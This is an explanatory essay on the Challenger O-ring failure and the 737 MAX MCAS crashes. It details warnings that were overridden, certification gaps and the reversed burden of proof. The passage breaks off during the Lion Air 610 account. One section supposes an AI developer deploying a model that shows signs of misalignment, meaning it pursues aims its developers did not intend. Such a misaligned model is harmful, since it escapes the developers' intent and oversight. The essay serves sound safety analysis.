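# Challenger and the Boeing 737 MAX as precedents for deploying suspect systems under pressure

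## The two accidents and the terms used to explain them

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart off the coast of Florida on 28 January 1986, 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed a little over four months later, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard.

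Writers on engineering failure often pair the cases because each involved a suspect system, meaning one that goes into use while people inside the responsible organisation have documented, unresolved doubts about its safety. The doubts concerned a rubber seal in the shuttle and a piece of flight-control software in the airliner. How each one failed is largely agreed, but people still dispute who knew what, how serious the doubts looked at the time, and why the organisations went ahead.

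### Challenger and the O-ring seal

The shuttle lifted off using three liquid-fuel engines and two solid rocket boosters, which flanked a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. NASA, the US space agency, split responsibility for the shuttle among its field centres. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report to the President* (1986), Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, was responsible for the boosters, main engines and tank, while Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter and Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled and launched the shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a private contractor with a plant in Utah, made the boosters under Marshall's supervision. NASA headquarters in Washington oversaw them all, and one of its senior officials chaired the last formal review before each flight. President Reagan appointed the Commission, led by former secretary of state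 William Rogers, to investigate the accident.

Each booster motor reached Florida in four segments, which workers stacked on end at the launch site. At each field joint, where two segments met, the rim of the upper segment fitted into a channel in the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran round the joint to keep burning gas inside, with the second as a backup to the first, and putty shielded them from the heat. The seal needed gas pressure to work. At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push the putty forward, squeeze the air ahead of it, and force the first ring into the gap between the metal faces. But the same pressure also bent the joint and widened that gap, by as much as 0.029 inch at the first ring, within about six-tenths of a second. The ring had to be springy enough to follow the metal as it moved. If it was too stiff, it lagged,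 and hot gas could slip past it (blow-by) and burn it (erosion).

Cold stiffens the rubber in an O-ring. The Rogers Commission found that a compressed ring at 75 degrees Fahrenheit regains its shape five times as readily as one at 30 degrees. The air temperature at Challenger's launch was 36 degrees, 15 degrees lower than at any earlier launch, and the coldest point on the failed joint was about 28. The tight fit of the joint's metal parts probably made sealing harder. The gap between them averaged about 0.004 inch, which squeezed the ring against all three walls of its groove and left no space for gas to get behind it and push it into place. In small-scale tests after the accident, rings in a gap that tight failed to seal at 25 degrees and did not consistently seal without blow-by until the temperature reached 55. The test rigs could not reproduce all the conditions in a full-size joint,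 so the results are better evidence that cold mattered than of the exact temperature at which the seal would fail.

The first sign of trouble was a puff of smoke from the lowest field joint of the right-hand booster, which cameras recorded 0.678 second after ignition. The smoke stopped within three seconds, and the ascent looked normal for most of the next minute. The Commission could not determine whether the leak continued unseen or debris from the burning fuel plugged the hole until steering movements and high winds shook it loose. A flame appeared at the joint at about 59 seconds and had breached the external tank by 65 seconds. At about 72 seconds the booster broke free of its lower strut, the tank collapsed, and aerodynamic forces broke the orbiter apart. The crew had no means of escape while the boosters were burning, and ground controllers could have done nothing to help.

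### The 737 MAX and MCAS

Boeing, the American aircraft manufacturer, built the first 737 in the 1960s, and the MAX was the fourth generation of the design. It competed mainly with the A320neo, made by the European manufacturer Airbus. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must certify a design before airlines can fly it. Under a practice known as delegated certification, the manufacturer's employees do part of that work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017, and the plane began carrying passengers that May.

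The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was software in the aircraft's flight control computer. It responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stops producing enough lift. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures it. When the reading was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without any command from the pilots. The original version used only one sensor at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate MCAS in an aircraft that was flying normally, and it could activate again after the pilots had countered it. Pilots could stop MCAS with two cockpit switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser.

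The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew used those switches. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a mechanic in Denpasar had just fitted a second-hand sensor, rebuilt by a repair firm in Florida, to the left side of the aircraft. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS forced the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat saw what was happening and told the crew what to do, and they landed safely. The captain wrote up several of the warnings but did not mention the switches. A different crew flew the aircraft the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, 13 minutes after takeoff.

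The Ethiopian aircraft had no known faults when it left Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Its left sensor began to give false readings soon after a normal takeoff, MCAS activated four times, and the flight lasted six minutes. The committee relied on an interim report by Ethiopian investigators for these details.

### Proximate, contributing and root causes

Accident investigators use "cause" in several senses, and much of the disagreement over these cases comes from mixing them up. The proximate cause is the failure that led directly to the loss. For Challenger that was a failed seal, and for the MAX it was a false sensor reading and software that acted on it.

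Contributing causes are a much larger class. In their final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators counted anything as a contributing factor if the accident would have been less likely or less severe without it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that they found nine, including the decision to make MCAS depend on a single sensor. Poor pilot training was another contributor, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). The definition is sensible for preventing crashes because it includes everything worth fixing. It is not much use for assigning blame, because it lists a design decision at Boeing and a gap in a maintenance log together without ranking them.

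Identifying a root cause is supposed to rank the causes of an accident. The root cause is the condition furthest back in the chain whose correction would have prevented the accident and others like it. But investigators can always ask "why?" once more, and nothing in the wreckage shows them where to stop.

Two official inquiries into Challenger agreed on the physical cause, the failure of a badly designed booster joint, and the evidence for it was plentiful and consistent. The Rogers Commission checked the tank, the engines, the orbiter, the cargo and the possibility of sabotage, and ruled each of them out. Meanwhile, a salvage team had recovered pieces of the right booster with a hole burned through the joint, in the same place where film showed smoke and flame. The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the same evidence, held ten hearings of its own, and reached the same conclusion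 in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986).

The Rogers Commission and the House committee disagreed about what led to the failure. The Commission blamed the way the decision to launch was made. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the recent trouble with the O-rings, or that Thiokol's engineers had argued against launching in a teleconference the evening before. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. The House committee thought the underlying problem was years of bad technical judgment by senior people at NASA and its contractor, not poor communication. It pointed out that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, including through at least one detailed briefing at headquarters, and nobody had suggested grounding the fleet.

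The Commission and the House committee agreed on more of the facts than this suggests. The committee accepted that Marshall should have passed the engineers' warning about the cold to senior officials. The two bodies disagreed about what those officials would have done with it. The officials had kept the shuttle flying after the earlier briefing about worn seals, which is a reason to doubt the Commission's confidence that they would have delayed the launch. Still, a general briefing is different from learning, hours before launch, that the contractor's own engineers want to wait. No test can settle the question, but the answer affects what NASA needed to fix. If the Commission was right, NASA mainly needed better channels for bad news. The House committee thought NASA was already circulating too much information and doing too little to sort out what mattered.

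An inquiry's remit also limits what it examines. The Commission did not take its mandate to include reviewing budgets or interfering with the work of Congress. The House committee that examined the Challenger accident had authorised the shuttle's funding, and it conceded that the committee, Congress and the administration had all helped to create the pressure to fly. Party politics can also affect an inquiry. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the 2020 House report on the MAX, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* records that Republicans on the committee responsible called it partisan. The report's judgments about motive should therefore be treated with care. The charge of partisanship matters less for its account of events in the air, which that committee took largely from the crash investigators.

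### Five accounts of who or what was to blame

Most explanations of the two cases belong to one of five families.

- **Technical error:** engineers honestly misjudged a joint, or a piece of software, that they did not fully understand.
- **Managers' choice:** managers knew of the danger, or should have known, and put schedule or sales first, a reading of the Rogers Commission's findings that has dominated discussion of Challenger, according to NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall.
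- **Normalized danger:** people came to accept as normal what their own earlier standards counted as a fault, a process that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalization of deviance.
- **Failed oversight:** the people whose job was to check the work were absent, too weak or too close to those they were checking, as when, in the Rogers Commission's example, no one thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference before the launch.
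- **Outside pressure:** Congress, customers and competitors made caution expensive, for instance through the target of 24 shuttle flights a year that the House committee of 1986 blamed for unsafe launches.

Official inquiries tend to combine several of these explanations. The House Transportation Committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) also lists production pressure among the report's main findings. Weak oversight and outside pressure are compatible with almost any view of what the decision-makers were thinking. Honest error and knowing choice are harder to reconcile, at least for the same person at the same moment, because a manager who sincerely believed the seal would hold was not knowingly risking the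 crew's lives. Much of the blame therefore depends on what people believed before the accidents, which is the hardest thing to establish in both cases.

### Why people concerned with AI cite these cases

The worry in AI is about a similar decision, in which a company has signs that a new model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend and would not accept. The signs are ambiguous, a rival is about to release its own model, and a delay would hurt the company. Outsiders seldom see how a company argues through such a decision, but they can with Challenger and the MAX, in unusual detail. The Rogers Commission published sworn testimony from engineers and managers about the same telephone call, and the House Transportation Committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

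The cases are also evidence of how much a formal safety review is worth, which matters because AI developers run their own before releasing a model. Challenger had gone through every stage of NASA's process, yet the Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in the several inches of paper from the flight's readiness reviews.

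## How Challenger was cleared to launch despite damaged seals on earlier flights

Engineers first saw the booster joint behave wrongly in tests in September 1977, more than eight years before the accident. NASA and Thiokol then repeatedly judged the joint good enough to fly, recording their reasons each time. The January 1986 launch decision relied on those reasons.

### The pressure tests of 1977 and 1978

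Thiokol modelled its joint on that of the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record and a single O-ring in each joint. In the Titan, insulation on neighbouring segments pressed together and kept most of the hot gas away from the ring. Thiokol used putty instead and added a second ring, which made the joint longer and easier to bend. Its engineers calculated that pressure during firing would push the joint's metal faces together and squeeze the rings tighter.

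In September 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times firing pressure. The case wall bulged outwards more than the thicker, stiffer steel at the joint, which bent the joint open, and both O-rings leaked. Engineers called this bending joint rotation. According to NASA's history of Marshall, Thiokol had pressurised the same hardware 20 times and the leaks came only in the last few cycles, so the company concluded that the joint was sound. It proposed careful assembly and shims, small metal clips that would keep the parts tightly aligned.

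Some of Marshall's own engineers drew the opposite conclusion from the test. Leon Ray reported in October 1977 that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and recommended reshaping the joint. In January 1978 he drafted a memo, which his branch chief John Miller signed, warning of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". More pressure tests that summer forced oil past the rings. Thiokol replied that the test pressure was higher than flight pressure and that very little oil had escaped. Ray and Miller's second memo, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and raised the new concern that rotation could lift the second ring off the surface it was meant to seal. The Rogers Commission found no reply to the memos, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. Ray also took the data to two seal manufacturers, one of which told him the gap was larger than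 any it had dealt with.

Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol, largely because complete motors kept firing on the test stand without leaking. Those firings were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the motors lay on their sides and workers crawled inside after assembly to fill holes in the putty, which crews did not do for a launch. Managers also deferred to Thiokol because Marshall's expertise was in liquid-fuelled engines. Ray and Miller wanted a better joint in the hardware that Thiokol had yet to build, but they never asked NASA to ground the shuttle.

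### The ratings of 1980 and 1982

NASA graded important parts by what would happen if they failed. The failure of a Criticality 1 part could by itself destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. Criticality 1R meant the consequences were just as bad but a backup existed. In November 1980 NASA rated the field joint 1R because it had a second O-ring as a backup.

The text of the entry contradicted the rating. According to the entry, once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure, nobody could verify that the second ring would work, and it was "not known" whether that ring would seal if the first one failed. When investigators showed the wording to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at Johnson at the time of the accident, he said he would have called it Criticality 1.

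Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's management that Ray had been right about the second ring, and on 17 December it changed the rating to Criticality 1. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as "loss of mission, vehicle and crew". NASA's rules required most shuttle systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and a colleague told the Rogers Commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection.

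Despite the new rating, most managers and engineers at Marshall and Thiokol still treated the second ring as a working backup in all but rare cases. They thought it would lose contact only if a joint combined the widest channel, the thinnest rim and the smallest ring that the drawings allowed, and that even then it could stop a leak in the first fraction of a second, before the joint rotated. The argument was reasonable but incomplete. Allan McDonald, who ran the motor project at Thiokol, had the records searched and learned of only one joint in the shuttle's history with such a bad fit.

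But the argument left out temperature. The people who made it in 1982 had considered only the dimensions of the parts, not the stiffness of a cold ring, which matters even in a well-fitted joint. The official list also did not contain the exception for well-fitted joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, suggested to McDonald that under a Criticality 1 rating no one was allowed to count the second ring as a backup, and he agreed. McDonald himself had learned of the rating change only in August 1985.

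### Damage in flight, and a new standard for it

After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found a burn 0.053 inch deep in one of the field-joint rings. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never touch the rings. Marshall did not report the burn at the headquarters review before the next flight.

After a February 1984 flight returned with more burned rings, Marshall and Thiokol worked out how much burning they could accept. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from a ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. That left a margin of about 5 percent. The headquarters review approved the next flight on this basis, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inch.

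A safety check was making the damage more frequent. After stacking the booster segments, crews pumped gas into the space between the two rings to check for leaks. At low pressure the putty could hold the gas and hide a bad ring, so engineers raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition the holes directed hot gas onto the ring. Field joints had shown one case of damage in the first nine flights, but after the change to 200 pounds, more than half the flights had field-joint damage. NASA and Thiokol both knew that the check could cause holes, but kept it to make sure the rings were properly seated.

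The flight of 24 January 1985 was the coldest yet, with the O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit. Gas blew past the primary O-ring in a field joint on each booster, blackening the grease along an arc of 80 degrees on one and 110 degrees on the other. Heat also reached a secondary O-ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall in February that cold had made the leaks more likely and that they could happen again on the next flight. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

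That warning lost detail as it moved up the levels of review. Before each launch, a Flight Readiness Review went from the contractor (Level IV) to the project office at Marshall (Level III), then to Johnson (Level II) and finally to headquarters (Level I). An 18-page analysis at Marshall became a single chart at headquarters that did not mention temperature.

Thiokol then measured how well a compressed ring stayed in contact with metal plates as they moved apart. At 100 degrees it stayed in contact, and at 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The test showed that a cold ring was a poor backup once the joint had opened. It did not show that a real joint would leak at 50 degrees, because the plates had no gas pressure to help push the ring into place.

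### The launch constraint and its six waivers

In June 1985, engineers took apart a motor from a warm flight in April and found the worst seal damage so far. It was in a nozzle joint, which has a different design from a field joint. The first ring had never sealed. It had lost 0.171 inch, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the second ring had burned too.

In July, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint. By definition, the constraint barred flights until engineers had solved the problem or had good grounds for thinking that it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy also had the authority to lift the constraint, and he waived it for each of the six flights before the Challenger accident. He testified that he understood a constraint to mean that each readiness review had to address the problem and check that the damage was still within past experience.

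Mulloy's explanation for the burned-out ring was that the nozzle joint had passed its leak check at only 100 pounds per square inch, so the putty could have hidden a faulty ring. A check at 200 pounds, he said, should prevent a repeat. Ride asked why a result that had discredited the erosion limit for the nozzle joint had not also cast doubt on the limit for the field joint. Mulloy answered that field joints were already getting the stronger check. A leak check on the ground could catch faulty assembly, but it was a poor test of whether a ring would keep up with a moving joint in the cold. The constraint never covered the field joints, and Marshall did not report it to Level II, although NASA's rules required it to.

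Headquarters received a detailed briefing on the joints on 19 August 1985. Marshall and Thiokol called the lack of a good second seal in the field joint "most critical" and recommended faster work on a remedy. They also advised that flights could safely continue if the joints were clean, properly squeezed and leak-checked at 200 pounds. The briefing did not include the results on cold rings.

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, had written to his management on 31 July that if the same seal failure occurred in a field joint, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. He feared the loss of a crew. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seals, but only five of its 2,500 employees worked on the redesign full time, and team members complained that paperwork and other priorities were slowing them down.

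In December 1985, Marshall's head of engineering wanted long-standing problems closed, and Thiokol asked to close the O-ring items although the redesign was unfinished. Asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Rogers Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that the entry was a mistake and that he had never agreed to it. Because of the entry, the launch constraint did not come up as an open item in Challenger's readiness review.

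### The evening of 27 January 1986

High winds stopped Challenger's launch on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall as low as 18 degrees Fahrenheit overnight. Early that afternoon, Marshall asked Thiokol whether the cold was a concern, and engineers at the Utah plant met and decided that it was. McDonald, who was at Kennedy for the launch, told them to recommend a minimum launch temperature and to treat the question as an engineering decision.

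Marshall's managers came away from a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time with different impressions. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of its shuttle office, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich at Level II. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company had only raised questions that needed examining.

The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Marshall and Kennedy. Boisjoly argued that cold would stiffen the rings and thicken the grease around them, so the first ring would take longer to seal. He compared sealing with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The second ring could still catch a leak in the first 170 thousandths of a second after ignition, but its chances then fell, and after 330 thousandths they were slim. A cold first ring might therefore let gas through too late for the second to stop it.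 Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53 degrees, when the forecast for them was 29.

Marshall's managers questioned whether cold was to blame, because a flight in October 1985 had also shown blow-by with its rings at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered more of the joint. When they asked him to quantify his concern, he could say only that the conditions were moving "away from goodness". Some of Thiokol's other data weakened his case. Rings had sealed at 30 degrees in small tests with cold gas, and motors had fired on the test stand in cool weather without blow-by, though McDonald objected that workers had repaired the putty in those motors. Nobody on the call had plotted damage against temperature for every flight, including the undamaged ones. The 53-degree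 limit was only the lowest temperature anyone had flown at, and no calculation supported it.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. He later said he had been referring to the company's interpretation of some of its data. Reinartz said he thought the motor was qualified for 40 to 90 degrees. McDonald and Mulloy later argued over whether that range applied to every part of the motor or only to the average temperature of the fuel.

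Mulloy's reply became the best-known line of the evening: "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He told the Rogers Commission that he might have used some of those words but that people had taken them out of context. He said that there was no launch rule for joint temperature, and that he was objecting to inventing one the night before a flight when it might ground the shuttle until spring. He doubted that anyone outside the room at Kennedy had heard him.

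McDonald then added to the confusion by pointing out that the leak check pushed the first ring to the wrong side of its groove and the second to the right side. He meant that the cold would especially affect the first ring, which had farther to move, but several listeners thought he was offering a reason to launch.

Joe Kilminster, Thiokol's vice president for the booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues in Utah, but they took about 30. By Boisjoly's account, Jerald Mason, the most senior executive present, began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot again and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint, but both gave up when they saw they were persuading no one. Boisjoly recalled nobody speaking in favour of launching before the managers took over.

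Tests in which a ring with 0.125 inch cut away had still sealed reassured Mason, because that was about three times the erosion on the cold flight of 1985. When Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, questioned him, Mason agreed that the joint in those tests did not move. The tests therefore showed how much erosion a ring could survive, but not whether a cold ring could follow a joint as it opened, which was the engineers' concern. Four vice presidents made the final decision. Lund was reluctant. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund then agreed to the launch.

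At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told the others that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol now recommended launching. One of his reasons was that the second ring would seal if the first did not, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that ring more than three years earlier.

Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke, although Ben Powers, an engineer at Marshall, had told his superior that he supported Thiokol's original position "100 percent". According to NASA's history of Marshall, neither man told Hardy this. McDonald refused to sign the new recommendation, so Kilminster signed it. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz, and told them he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

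Soon afterwards Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that threatened the recovery of the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the argument over the O-rings. Reinartz testified that he had decided not to tell Level II. Mulloy defended the decision, saying that the launch broke no rule and that Level III had resolved the issue. At about 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that they had settled it. Lucas did not pass this on either, because he was outside the formal chain for launch decisions.

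### The reversed burden of proof

In an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was safe. McDonald said Marshall's reviewers questioned him closely about very minor defects, and he thought they were right to. Boisjoly testified that on 27 January the engineers instead had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. Lund, a manager, said he and his colleagues had found themselves looking for proof that the motor would not work, and could not find any. He realised only days later that they had switched roles, which he said he "should have detected".

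Both sides agreed that the data were inconclusive. Under the usual rule, which required proof that a launch was safe, the launch would have been delayed until the weather was warmer. It went ahead because its opponents were instead required to prove that it was unsafe.

Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have met the reversed standard. Challenger's two boosters had six field joints, and five held. If Boisjoly had "proved" that the cold would make the seals fail, he would have been wrong about five of the six. He could truthfully claim only that cold made a leak more likely, by an amount he did not know.

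Marshall's managers rejected this account. They denied asking anyone to prove the seal would fail, and said tough questioning was normal. Hardy had in effect offered Thiokol a veto. The managers also said they had not known that Thiokol's senior executives were in the room in Utah, or that its engineers still objected when it changed its recommendation. This is good evidence that Marshall did not order Thiokol to reverse itself. But it does not undermine Lund's testimony about what he thought he had to show, and his change of mind was essential to the reversal.

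The earlier reviews help explain why the two sides described the same call so differently. By January 1986, Marshall had repeatedly relied on an approved argument for flying with damaged rings. Its managers therefore thought Thiokol's engineers were asking for a change of policy and, according to NASA's history, wanted hard data before they would make one. The engineers thought they were refusing to go beyond what anyone had tested.

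## How MCAS was designed, certified and kept flying after the first crash

Boeing made its decisions about MCAS over several years, in simulator sessions, emails and short meetings, with no equivalent of the teleconference before Challenger's launch. Few people knew about all of these decisions. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the system without knowing that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He confirmed this in a 2020 interview with staff of the House Transportation Committee.

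### Larger engines and a lighter control column

In 2011 Boeing decided to put new engines on the existing 737 because it did not think it had time to design a new aircraft to compete with the A320neo. The new engines burned less fuel but were larger, and the 737 sat low to the ground. Boeing had designed it in the 1960s, when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, had only 17 inches of ground clearance, so Boeing mounted the new ones farther forward and higher up.

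This changed how the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack. When the nose was already high, adding thrust tended to raise it further, towards a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Certification requires a test called a wind-up turn, a tightening turn at high speed. Under FAA rules, the force on the control column must change smoothly throughout the turn. In the MAX, the resistance slackened as pilots pulled back, which made it easier to pull too far.

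Boeing's engineers first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so they turned to software called MCAS, which would push the nose down so that the pilot had to pull harder. Boeing had already put a system of the same name on the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. The MAX went into service without any of the safeguards in the tanker's version. The tanker's MCAS used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, had limited power to push the nose down and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

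### How MCAS gained power

The original MAX version of MCAS acted only at high speed, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force (the load on the aircraft in a hard manoeuvre) passed set limits. Airliners rarely fly in those conditions. MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

Boeing's test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, so the company extended MCAS to those speeds. A stabiliser has less effect in slower air and must move farther to compensate. The new limit on its movement was 2.5 degrees, more than four times the old one. Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX programme, approved the change on 30 March 2016, about a year before the FAA certified the aircraft.

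Boeing did not redo its safety analysis after the change. It had studied single and multiple failures beforehand and decided it did not need to repeat the work, and its table of hazards still gave the old limits. Boeing acknowledged this in a presentation to the FAA in December 2018 but maintained that it had broken no rule. It also says that it told the FAA several times about the wider speed range, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators that examined the certification after the crashes, found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion, so an FAA engineer relying on them would have been judging a weaker system than the one on the aircraft.

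MCAS used one angle-of-attack sensor on each flight and switched to the other on the next, without comparing their readings. The sensors stick out from the fuselage near the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The House Transportation Committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of such damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

### The four-second assumption

Aviation engineers rate a failure by how bad its effects could be. The FAA defines a catastrophic failure as one likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and under its guidance no single broken part should be able to cause one. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation during a wind-up turn as hazardous, the next rating down, and its assessment did not require a second sensor.

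The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing expected an unwanted MCAS activation to look like a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the electric motor suddenly drives the stabiliser towards its limit. Pilots learn a procedure for this that includes cutting power to the motor. FAA guidance assumed they would recognise the fault and respond within about four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents can take much longer.

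Boeing had some evidence of its own from 2012, when two of its test pilots faced a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn in a flight simulator. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cut-off switch and found the outcome "catastrophic" because he could no longer stop the aircraft from going too fast. On 1 November an engineer emailed the two pilots to ask whether trained crews would be quick enough to justify the hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that some would not be.

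Boeing kept the lower rating. In six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, it recorded both results and called the four-second response "typical". At least four Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf handled or received these documents. The House Transportation Committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the slow response, and no specific rule required them to. Teal and Leverkuhn said they had not known about it either.

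Teal also told the committee's staff he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene, which is a fair point. But Boeing's rating assumed that slow responses would be rare, and one of its own two test pilots had been slow. Two pilots are too few to show how often a crew would be slow. The sensible response would have been to test more pilots, or to design the system so that a slow one could survive. The test took place more than three years before Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser.

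The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that Boeing's simulator tests also did not evaluate all the other warnings that a failed sensor could set off at the same time. Pilots would have to notice the moving stabiliser while the control column shook to warn of a stall and their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

### The questions Boeing's engineers asked

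In December 2015 a Boeing engineer, who also did certification work for the FAA, asked colleagues whether a single failed sensor could trigger MCAS or whether something checked the reading. In June 2016, after the redesign, a test pilot flying at low speed found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabiliser. The same engineer saw in the flight data that the aircraft was oscillating and recommended filing a formal problem report.

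Two days after the flight, an engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether the test pilot's difficulty was a safety issue. The person who replied thought it probably was not, but accurately described the danger by adding that pilots could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A mistrim is a stabiliser position that forces the pilot to keep pulling or pushing on the column to hold the aircraft level.

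At a meeting on 22 June, the participants agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS would activate, which would stop it interfering in the low-speed manoeuvre, and saw no need for more flight tests. They also discussed a false high reading, and decided that other systems would also react to the fault, that MCAS's effect was small by comparison, and that MCAS did not need a redesign.

Boeing later explained that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage repeated MCAS activations with well-understood techniques, and had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. It recorded this reasoning in an email summary but not in the formal certification records. The reasoning holds only if pilots fully undo the effect of each activation before the next one begins. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, acknowledged to Congress in 2019 that the company had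 assumed they would.

### Why the manual left MCAS out

As early as 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes of a meeting that year, presenting it as a new function could mean "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabiliser. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training.

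That description was technically correct, and Boeing did not hide the system's existence from the FAA. Boeing points to repeated communications that named MCAS and called it new. In 2014 it gave Southwest Airlines a training presentation with two slides on MCAS. The stronger criticism is that Boeing described MCAS in a way that made close scrutiny less likely, and then gave pilots no description of it.

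On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual and training material, saying it was "completely transparent to the flight crew" and operated far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House Transportation Committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

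Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, later told the committee that manuals should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, without teaching them the details of every system. That is reasonable, since too much detail can make important information harder to find. It also fitted Boeing's belief that pilots would treat an MCAS failure as a runaway stabiliser, whatever the cause. But if that belief was wrong, pilots had no other way to work out what was happening. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim operating normally, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

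### What happened on Lion Air flight 610

The left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read too high. This set off the stall warning that shakes the control column, and produced false airspeed and altitude readings. A separate alert should have appeared when the left and right sensors disagreed, but a software error had disabled it on this aircraft and every other MAX without an optional display, more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but had not told airlines.

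MCAS did not act while the wing flaps were extended for takeoff. Once the crew retracted them, it responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time. The pilots could stop and reverse each push with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. The cycle kept repeating because the sensor was still giving a false reading.

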